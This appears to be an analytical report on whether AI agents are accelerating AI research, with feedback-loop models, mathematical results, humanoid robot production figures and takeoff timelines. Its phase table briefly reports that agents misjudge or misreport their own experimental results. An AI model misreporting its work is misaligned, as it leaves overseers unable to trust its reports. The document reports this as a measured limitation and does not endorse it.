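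GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate experiment, but none of the three models matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a difficult idea as well as thinking of one.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, and Owen and Bye picked it because it worked. Most research ideas fail, so a typical human team with the same chips and the same deadline might not have matched SDPO either. A fairer comparison would give several teams the same assignment. The result is also weak evidence about how well people and AI work together, which is how these companies do nearly all their research.

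### What the mathematical results add

The failures on InnovationEval came in a year when AI solved many problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. The Decoder described an early case from statistics. When researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once, some results look significant by chance. In 1995, two statisticians introduced a method that limits the share of false alarms among reported findings. GPT-5.6 helped a professor at the University of Pennsylvania settle one of the field's central open questions about this method.

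Larger results followed in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem, an algebraic version of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis published on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than people had resolved between 1992 and 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples to existing conjectures.

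It is no longer plausible that AI only carries out ideas people already had. Proving a famous conjecture usually takes ideas that many experts looked for and did not find. If these systems lacked something essential to originality, one would expect to notice it in mathematics.

But results in AI research are harder to check than mathematical proofs. A mathematician can check a proof step by step, often with software, and repeated attempts won't make a wrong proof correct. A training experiment gives a noisy score, which an agent can improve by luck, as Sol and Fable 5 did. Checking an idea properly may also take thousands of hours of chip time, or a training run so large that a company can afford only a few.

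People had also already decided that these mathematical problems were important. Choosing a research direction means deciding which of many unsolved problems should get scarce chips, and it often takes months to learn whether the choice was right. AI's success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that it can find a method than that it can choose a goal.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared rates of discovery in several fields. It found that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, though it predates the autumn's mathematical results. Discovery of optimizations, meaning better solutions to problems with a measurable score, had not accelerated dramatically. Optimization is the closest of the three to everyday AI research, so this finding counts against the largest claims of speedup. But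 METR could use only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their best optimizations secret.

### Which phases AI has taken over

By the second half of 2026, AI was doing most of the work in one of Epoch AI's six phases and a growing share in most of the others. The evidence is uneven, and these judgments apply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Phase | Who does most of it | Main evidence |
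|---|---|---|
| Decide | People | People set priorities at both companies, and planning is a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Design | Both | Agents design good experiments when someone else has set the problem and the score |
| Build | AI | Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code |
| Run | Both, with AI's share growing | Agents monitor and repair training runs, but have not shown that they can manage the largest ones alone |
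| Analyze | Both | Agents find the causes of many failures, but misjudge or misreport their own results |
| Communicate | Unclear | Agents can write reports, but people have to check them |

Building was the easiest phase to hand over to AI because code either passes its tests or fails them, and engineers can easily correct mistakes. Deciding is the hardest because decisions have no such clear test and mistakes are hard to correct. AI can do the tasks in between well if a person checks the results from time to time. This pattern supports the claim that AI has greatly reduced the labor of research, but it also means that people and chips still determine how quickly a project moves from one phase to the next.

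If labor has half the weight in research, as in the earlier example, a fourfold uplift would make progress roughly twice as fast, and the 2.7-fold uplift that allows for overconfidence would make it about 1.6 times as fast. If much of the extra output goes into work that barely affects the next model, the effective uplift might be only 1.5-fold, which gives a progress multiplier of about 1.2. A multiplier well below that is hard to believe, given how many chips the companies now allocate to agents instead of experiments.

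The pace of progress at Anthropic suggests a higher upper limit. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 was on the expected trend, but in November METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If AI help caused all of the speedup, and computing power grew no faster than usual, the software side of the research would have to be moving about three times as fast. METR's July note explains why such a conclusion is risky. Capabilities also depend on human researchers and training compute, whose effects would have to be estimated separately. The measurement comes late too, because research improvements show up only once a model contains them.

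The evidence is therefore consistent with a multiplier from about 1.2 to about 3. Values between 1.2 and 2 fit most of the measurements, but those measurements date largely from August 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since. A value above 2 is possible at Anthropic, but only if AI caused most of an acceleration that extra chips, new staff or a good human idea could also have produced.

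## Whether the measured feedback is strong enough to accelerate

Whether research will keep speeding up depends on how much more the next model helps, so even a large progress multiplier does not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues turned this question into a three-part condition. In September 2026, their rough calculation put the feedback at a little over half the level required for self-sustaining acceleration.

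### Three links in the loop

Each part describes one link in the software loop:

- The *return to research* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent.
- The second link is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes one percent more capable.
- The third is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent.

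Progress accelerates by itself when the product of the three exceeds one. This happens exactly when the feedback strength exceeds one, because the return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

"Research effort" here combines human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into one quantity. This lets Cunningham and colleagues use the history of human research to predict what AI research would achieve. But it assumes that extra effort from agents is as good at finding new ideas as extra effort from people, which is false in the apple-picking model.

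One estimate of the return to research comes from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of AI companies' staff and computing power. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did staff and computing power, so the estimated return is about 1.

For the third link, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute, so a one percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. Their formula uses *e* raised to the power of the score, which makes the third link 6.5.

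No one had good data for the second link, so its required size was calculated instead. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency. With a return of 1, a company then needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress speeds up only if the better model supplies more than that (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

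The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave no uplift at that time and that by now it gives the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). The product of the three links is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Meeting the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

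### Which way the errors push

Two of the researchers call this calibration "very loose" in a METR note. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate also covers only labor, which is one part of research effort. And the staff were rating Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the same uplift corresponds to more points, so each point accounts for less of it.

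The estimated return to research could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but it covers only pre-training. They also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that all software progress together amounts to a tenfold gain each year. The table shows how changing one input affects the calculation.

| Change to one input | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
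|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| The true uplift was 2.7-fold | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Labor has half the weight in research | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If Ho's estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the feedback is already strong enough to accelerate progress, but not if labor has only half the weight. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year now that companies run so many agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

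The weakness in the third link is the assumption that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best methods work only in large training runs. If so, those methods add less capability when the stock of chips is fixed. But researchers may have found them because companies kept paying for larger runs. With no new chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

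Spending gives another way to estimate the second link. If a company divides its research budget well, the share it spends on running agents equals the percentage by which research effort rises with one percent more agent labor. Data from 2023 suggest that one point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more agents. A company would have to spend about half of its research budget on agents to reach the threshold at 30 percent, and even the whole budget would not quite be enough at 15 percent. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low relative to the shares for staff and experiments. By this method the 9 percent figure looks too high, although the data are old.

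The calculation also leaves out some feedback. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues set this loop aside because it is slower. In another loop, AI can find ways to run agents more cheaply, and cheaper agents can do more research. METR's tests suggest that this loop is weak for now. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, human labor cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

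The most important error may come from averaging over 16 points. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the value of a point is probably rising. If the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

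### The return to research

Dividing growth rates can badly overstate the return to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this shortcut with fuller statistical methods in five areas of software.

| Field | Return from dividing growth rates | Return from a fuller method | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
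| Image recognition | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in playing strength into the computing time it saved, and measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. But this ratio equals the return only once progress has settled into a steady relationship with effort. In the fuller model, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency, so Stockfish's past pace would not have lasted.

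If the shortcut overstated the return for AI as much as it did for chess, the threshold would rise from 0.15 to about 0.45. The errors in the other four fields are much smaller, but each of those estimates relies on a single average rate of progress and on counts of people publishing in the field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway software loop.

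The evidence for low returns outside software is weak, so it gives little reason to expect low returns in AI. Erdil and colleagues found a return of about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, far below one. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together over the 66 years of data that it is hard to tell how one affects the other. The data were not enough to show that additional researchers had raised productivity at all.

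Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more direct estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used OpenAI's growth since late 2022, about 3.7-fold a year in compute spending and about 2.3-fold in staff, and gave compute two thirds of the weight. They compared this with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which implies a return of about 0.96. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, only labor's third of research effort could grow, and the return would fall to about 0.32.

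The estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimated return. That return would have to triple to get back to one with a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether agents can make up for scarce chips

The one-third figure assumes that labor can always replace some compute, at a steadily worsening rate. If it can't, the second link will weaken further as agents multiply. Whitfill and Wu tried to test this assumption using data on hiring and spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but their two calculations gave opposite answers.

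The first estimate counts raw computing power. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. For each one percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by 2.58 percent. This is an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

The second calculation counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute got cheaper, but the amount needed for the largest models grew faster than the price fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and a full-size experiment needs a hundred times as much of it, the experiment costs ten times as much. The price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than people, which suggests that they could not easily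 do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

Which calculation is more accurate therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments or have to test ideas at close to full scale.

The data are too limited to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but any change in it over time would. By holding it constant, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. The first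 result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level where chips start to impose a ceiling.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition includes only narrow capabilities, so AI could quickly get better at speeding up training while hardly improving at running a business.

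Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if each gain in efficiency keeps improving them about as much as before. That might not happen if these capabilities depend on data that companies can't easily collect or generate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, while progress in messier fields is slow.

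One measure of broad ability is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. If AI kept getting better at research while its score on this index barely rose, the acceleration would look largely limited to research.

The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver by computer, which leaves out much of the economy. A rising score also would not show how much of the gain came from better algorithms rather than more chips or training data.

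Acceleration within AI research could be temporary if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. At first, making that part one percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by half a percent. Once AI has made it ten times as efficient, the total cost is 55 percent of the original, and a further one percent gain in that part raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 percent. The feedback may exceed one at the start and then fade, unless AI learns to improve the other part.

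Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in November could be a temporary increase or the start of a longer acceleration, and the two would look much the same at first.

### When a whole field amplifies itself

Most of these calculations treat AI development as a single loop, but companies also learn from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies this with a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. In AI research, gains grow from one development cycle to the next when

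R = χ*a* ÷ σ

is greater than one. Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and development to reach the next model, and σ is how fast progress gets harder.

For instance, a gain might raise research productivity by 15 percent while making further progress 10 percent harder. If 60 percent of the benefit gets through the development process, productivity rises by 9 percent and R is 0.9, so the gains fade. If better testing lets 80 percent through, productivity rises by 12 percent and R is 1.2. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by improving its development process, without a more capable model.

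In Burtsev's simplest model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but does not change R, so rapid progress does not prove that R exceeds one.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast feedback can raise capability. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the extra capability from feedback can grow by at most 44 percent a year, however fast the research goes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a related argument to show that capabilities could approach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle kept shrinking toward zero. Capabilities can also grow faster than exponentially forever without reaching infinity at any date. This happens, for example, if the growth rate rises by a fixed amount, rather than a fixed factor, with each tenfold gain in capability.

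Burtsev's most distinctive result is that a field can amplify its gains even when no single company does. For example, an advance worth 10 units of research ability at one of three companies might produce 6 more units there in the next cycle and 2.5 at each of the other two, through published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs. The first company's new gain is smaller than its original advance, but the three together gain 11 units, and then 12.1 in the cycle after that. R is 0.6 for each company and 1.1 for the field.

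In Burtsev's simulations, a group of companies that benefited from one another's advances took 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A group with stronger internal feedback loops but little exchange took 6.1 years, despite putting in more effort. He chose the input values to illustrate the mechanism, and no one has measured how much companies gain from one another's advances. Secrecy at the leading laboratories must reduce this exchange, but a study of Anthropic or OpenAI alone would still miss any benefits that pass to competitors and come back.

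### What would settle the matter

Companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the compute used to train models since 2024, and to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running agents. These figures would improve the estimate of the return to research. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run would improve the estimate for the third link.

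The second link needs evidence on how much a better model adds to research. Companies could report what share of their technical advances came from AI, or compare what agents, people and mixed teams achieve on real training problems on the same budget. They could get more convincing evidence by randomly assigning some teams a new model and others the previous one. If the new model scored two points higher on the index, its users would have to get about a third more research done to meet the threshold. Companies would need to repeat the experiment with later models, since the amount of research each point adds is probably changing.

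To learn how well labor can replace compute, a company could randomly vary the number of researchers and chips it gives its teams, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would double progress but doubling the researchers alone would add only 10 percent, adding many AI agents would not help much.

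Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing statistics, and that experiments would now be more useful. One set would control which algorithms and training data each model uses, to distinguish gains due to better data from those due to better methods. A second would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful methods each group discovers. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few companies can afford runs at the largest scale.

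Even with better data, the standard economic model of research may describe past research well but fail when a company can add a million artificial researchers at once. Economists designed the model for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it has no hard limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress.

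## Whether robots can multiply fast enough to matter

Forethought estimates that once AI can do all the work, robots and other automated machines could build enough new machines to double their stock in about a year. At the 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of industrial robots would take about eight years to double.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts the stock of factory robots at 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The stock had more than doubled in seven years, which fits the six years Davidson and Hadshar give for the last doubling, but growth has since slowed a little. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, while the stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. To double the stock in one year, factories would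 have to install more than 5 million robots, over eight times as many. The federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

Today's growth depends on how many robots customers want, so this gap does not refute the one-year estimate. Installations fell 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany in 2025. Both countries are major robot makers, so the likely cause was a lack of orders. The estimate describes what industry could do if it no longer needed people and put most of its output into growth.

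A much larger robot industry would be affordable. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. The total is less than half of what TSMC invested in 2025. But most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place, and buying more of them would leave much of a factory's work to people. Forecasts of rapid growth therefore usually involve more flexible machines, especially humanoid robots.

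### How many humanoids there are

Published counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by almost a factor of two. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 shipped by Chinese companies, or 97 percent of the world total. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint's figure of 43.1 percent for the world market share of AgiBot, a Chinese maker. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half, so that share implies a world total of only about 22,500.

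The counts probably use different definitions, since some humanoids have wheels instead of legs and many are small. The robotics federation found that companies sold only about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimeters in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). UBTech, one of the better-known makers of full-size models, sold 921 of them in the first half of 2026 (Gasgoo, *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue*, 2026).

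Growth is fast on any of these definitions. Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of them in 2025, according to the prospectus described in Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree had built about 18,000 by August 12, 2026. Its running total was therefore doubling about every five months.

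The market researcher IDC forecasts that yearly humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030, growing by almost 95 percent a year (Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026)). This implies shipments of about 18,000 in 2025 and 35,000 in 2026, and both counts for the first half of 2026 are ahead of that pace. If the forecast holds, makers will have shipped about a million humanoids by the end of 2030. Even then, they would make fewer humanoids a year than the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

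Tesla's plans go much further. In Fremont, California, where it used to build two of its car models, it has set up a humanoid line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. A second line in Texas is eventually supposed to make 10 million a year, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Tesla has not disclosed its output, but The Information reported that it was building several hundred robots a week in August and wanted to exceed 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Fred Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. At full capacity, the Fremont line would make about 20,000 a week.

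So the number of humanoids is already growing at least as fast as Forethought expects for self-copying robots at first. But people are building these humanoids, with parts from suppliers who also rely on people. Output of a new product often grows this quickly while existing factories switch over to making it. If the robots did the work themselves, a yearly doubling could continue after the supply of workers ran out.

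### Cheap robots that cannot yet do the work

Humanoids have become cheap before becoming useful. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to $300 million. Even if all of it came from its 9,700 humanoids, they cost only about $31,000 each on average, which is close to the cost Binder assumed and less than a third of Forethought's figure.

At $31,000, a robot that did $240,000 of work a year, as in Forethought's example, would pay for itself in less than seven weeks, and factories would buy every one they could get. But demand from factories is weak. The robotics federation cites the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, along with safety standards and the cost of training and maintenance. It adds that most current uses are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. A robot that lasted two years would cover its price by doing about $15,500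 of work a year, well under half of a US manual worker's pay. The weak demand suggests that most humanoids' work is worth less than that after the cost of supervision and repairs.

Tesla uses most of its robots for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do set tasks in closely supervised areas. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability all needed more work. He expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then begin deliveries to other companies.

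The hands are the hardest part. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant use, and they can't heal like skin. One of Tesla's engineers said its custom gears still had reliability problems too. On another 2026 call, which AllMind transcribed, Musk said there was "no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks". He has an interest in playing down his competitors, and Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. But Musk's description also fits Tesla's own robots.

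An estimate of how quickly the number of robots could double should use the number of hours a robot works before a person has to step in. Manufacturers report shipments and revenue much more readily than this figure. The use of remote operation and supervised areas suggests that it is still low for most jobs. Even a robot that works alone for eight hours on one simple task might be useless at another.

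Durability matters too. Musk said Tesla still had to make sure that its robot would not wear out after a month. If a set of robots needed a year to build an equal set but lasted only a month, they would wear out long before they had replaced themselves. The effect is smaller for the whole economy, because robots are a small part of what it must build. If robots wore out ten times sooner, the effect would be roughly the same as if they cost ten times as much, which would lengthen Binder's doubling time by less than a factor of two. But a robot that lasted one month instead of five years would wear out 60 times sooner, which is outside the range he tested.

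Better AI could improve the robots quickly if control is the main problem. Tesla lacks a fleet of robots to collect data, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Building them would take ten to twenty weeks at 1,000 a week. Tesla could then install a new AI model on every robot within days. Gears that wear out would take longer to fix, because engineers have to run new designs for months to find out whether they last.

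### Where robots already make robots and chips

Robots already help make the parts of other robots. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that 96,400 of them went to the electrical and electronics industry. Another 78,700 went to the metal and machinery industry, 44 percent more than in 2024. These industries make circuit boards, motors and gears for robots, as well as servers, but most of their output is for other products.

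Huayan Robotics, a Chinese company, makes joints, motors and arms for humanoids, and also sells robots that work beside people. Its interim results, *截至2026年6月30日止六个月之中期业绩公告* (2026), describe a plan with a partner to have 10,000 robots tending computer-controlled machine tools within three years. These tools cut metal parts, including parts for robots. Huayan's revenue grew by only 0.6 percent in the first half of 2026, so its robots still contribute little to making more robots.

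Chip factories look much more automated than other factories. In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers in sealed boxes between machines, and robot arms inside the machines load and unload them, so people hardly ever touch a wafer. Huayan also sells motion platforms for inspecting wafers that can return to the same position to within 50 nanometers.

But this automation does little for the chip-production loop, which needs more fabs, because moving wafers doesn't help build them. People pour the foundations, install the pipes and ducts, assemble and align the machines, and repair them when they fail. These jobs vary from day to day and often take place in cramped spaces, so they need dexterity that humanoids lack.

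### Objections to the one-year estimate

The factories in Forethought's estimate buy steel, electricity, transport and parts from the rest of the economy, so critics can fairly object that automation would have to reach every supplier as well. Forethought accepts this, and Binder's calculation, which includes the suppliers, gives a similar doubling time. Including suppliers therefore changes the estimated doubling time little, but it makes full automation a much stronger assumption.

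Tesla's robot has about 10,000 parts, and its production can rise only as fast as the slowest supplier's output. Musk said there was no existing supply chain for the robot, so Tesla had to build one or make the parts itself. The Information reported misaligned parts and suppliers that could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

Small gaps in automation limit physical growth just as they limit research. If people still do 2 percent of the work along the whole supply chain, and their number stays the same, output can grow at most 50-fold, which is fewer than six doublings. Ten doublings would require the human share to fall to about 0.1 percent, or to about 1 percent if ten times as many people moved into those jobs.

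Another objection is that building factories faster costs more. Forethought agrees, which is one reason it does not treat its five-month payback figure as a doubling time. Doubling that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. Forethought thinks the extra cost would be small if robots doubled every two years, and that converting existing factories could avoid much of it early on.

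Tesla's conversion supports the second point. Tesla stopped making the two cars in Fremont in early May 2026, and said in its second-quarter filing that construction for the robot began after it removed their production lines (Tesla). By October 21 it had made its first production-quality robots there. The conversion took less than six months, but Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach full speed because parts of the robot's design are still changing.

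Minerals and energy could also run short. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the final number of robots more than raw materials do. They note that shortages have never stopped world economic growth, because producers used less, found substitutes or mined more efficiently. This is only partly reassuring, since the world economy grew by a few percent a year and producers had decades to adapt. Higher prices would encourage new mines, but opening one often takes years.

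Solar power shows how energy could limit the speed of growth as well as its extent. With current technology, a panel takes very roughly a year to generate as much energy as its production used. If new panels supplied all the energy for making more panels, their number could not double much faster than once a year. If half the energy went to robots, steel and everything else, doubling would take about twice as long. Existing power stations could support the first few doublings, so an initial doubling time of one year is still possible. Doubling every week would need far better energy technology. Duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a few days with sunlight as its only energy source, so such fast growth is physically possible, but no one knows how to build industrial equipment that can do the same.

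The later acceleration depends on learning curves, which may not hold if production jumps. In the historical data, production and research grew together over many years, so it is hard to tell whether costs fell because companies made more units or because engineers had more time. The curves also vary widely by industry, with costs halving after one to two and a half doublings of production in computer hardware but after up to ten in some chemical and energy industries.

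Whether the doubling time falls as years pass or as the number of robots grows makes little difference at first. If it starts at one year and halves every three years, ten doublings take about 6.3 years. If it instead halves after every three doublings, they take about 5.4 years. The difference is much larger by thirty doublings, which take about ten years in the first case and six in the second.

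Highly capable AI might learn more than people do from each robot built. If it learned ten times as much, the gain would equal a little over three extra doublings of experience, which would halve the doubling time one extra time. After that, costs would fall along the same curve as before. AI could gain more than this if it got past a limit that would have stopped human engineers, or if it produced on the first try designs that people could reach only by trial and error.

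### From a million robots to a billion

The initial doubling time affects the result far more than most of these corrections do. Growing from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings. The table starts from the million humanoids that IDC's forecast implies by the end of 2030 and assumes none wear out.

| Time per doubling | Years to reach one billion | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 | 2036 |
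| One year | 10 | 2040 |
| Two years | 20 | 2050 |
| Six years, as in the last doubling of industrial robots | 60 | 2090 |
| Eight years, as at the 2025 growth rate | 80 | 2110 |

The dates also assume that robots can take over the work by the end of 2030. If hands and durability take another five years to solve, every date becomes five years later. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the date becomes ten years later.

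AI progress could benefit long before there are a billion robots. If each of TSMC's nearly 20 unfinished factories needed 10,000 workers at its busiest, 200,000 capable robots could replace them all, and Tesla's line at full capacity would make that many in ten weeks. ASML and other suppliers would still have to make the machines inside the factories, and they would need robots too. Robots' abilities are therefore a more urgent problem for the chip-production loop than their number.

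Shipments alone won't reveal whether the physical loop has begun, since they could keep doubling for years with people doing all the work. Better evidence would be:

- Human hours per robot fall steadily at the suppliers as well as in final assembly, while output rises.
- Factories reorder humanoids for ordinary production, and the robots work for months without remote operators.
- Production of gears, motors, machine tools and power equipment grows much faster than the number of people who make them.
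- Builders finish fabs and power stations sooner, with smaller crews.

The first of these would be the most informative, because it measures the part of the work that still limits growth. In 2026, robot makers were still hiring people and looking for suppliers in order to expand.

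## Which loop closes first, and forecasts of when

The software loop has a long head start. AI agents already write most of the code at Anthropic, while robot makers, mines and chip factories still depend on people at nearly every step. Each cycle of the software loop is also shorter, because a new model takes months to build and a new fab takes years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI comes to far exceed human ability once it contributes substantially to research. It therefore depends on how much AI can improve through software before physical production speeds up. If software progress stalls first, takeoff speed also depends on how long it takes to get more chips.

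### Software accelerates before the chip supply changes

Software progress could accelerate on its own if the feedback strength exceeds one while the chip supply is still growing at its ordinary rate. For this to happen, AI researchers would have to make up for scarce experiments by needing fewer of them or learning more from small ones.

Such a takeoff would probably last between six months and two years. In the earlier example with a return to research of 1.2, the software loop went through 18 doublings in about eight months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work) within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at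 about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Robots and new fabs would add little during these eight months. Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year would not double in that time, and a fab begun at the start would still be under construction. Robots would matter mainly afterward, when a much more capable AI needed things built.

The early signs would mostly be inside AI companies. Capabilities would keep accelerating through several generations of models while chip purchases stayed on trend, and each new model would raise researchers' output by a larger percentage than the one before.

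### Software stalls and more chips restart it

Suppose instead that experiments are hard to replace with labor. If labor and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited AI labor can only double research effort. After that, research effort grows as fast as the stock of chips. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year and a return to research of about one, algorithmic efficiency would also grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little less than its recent threefold pace. During this stall, AI would therefore progress much as it did in the early 2020s, but from a higher level of ability.

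Ideas, including some that work only in large training runs, would pile up while researchers waited for chips. The opening of a new generation of data centers could then bring a burst of progress.

This sequence might take five to fifteen years. The first spurt in software progress could be over in about a year. New fabs would need another three to five years to reach full output, or somewhat less if AI engineers sped up the work. Robots would have to become good enough to do most of the building before computing power could grow much faster than investment alone allows. If the number of robots then doubled every year or two, software progress would speed up again some years later.

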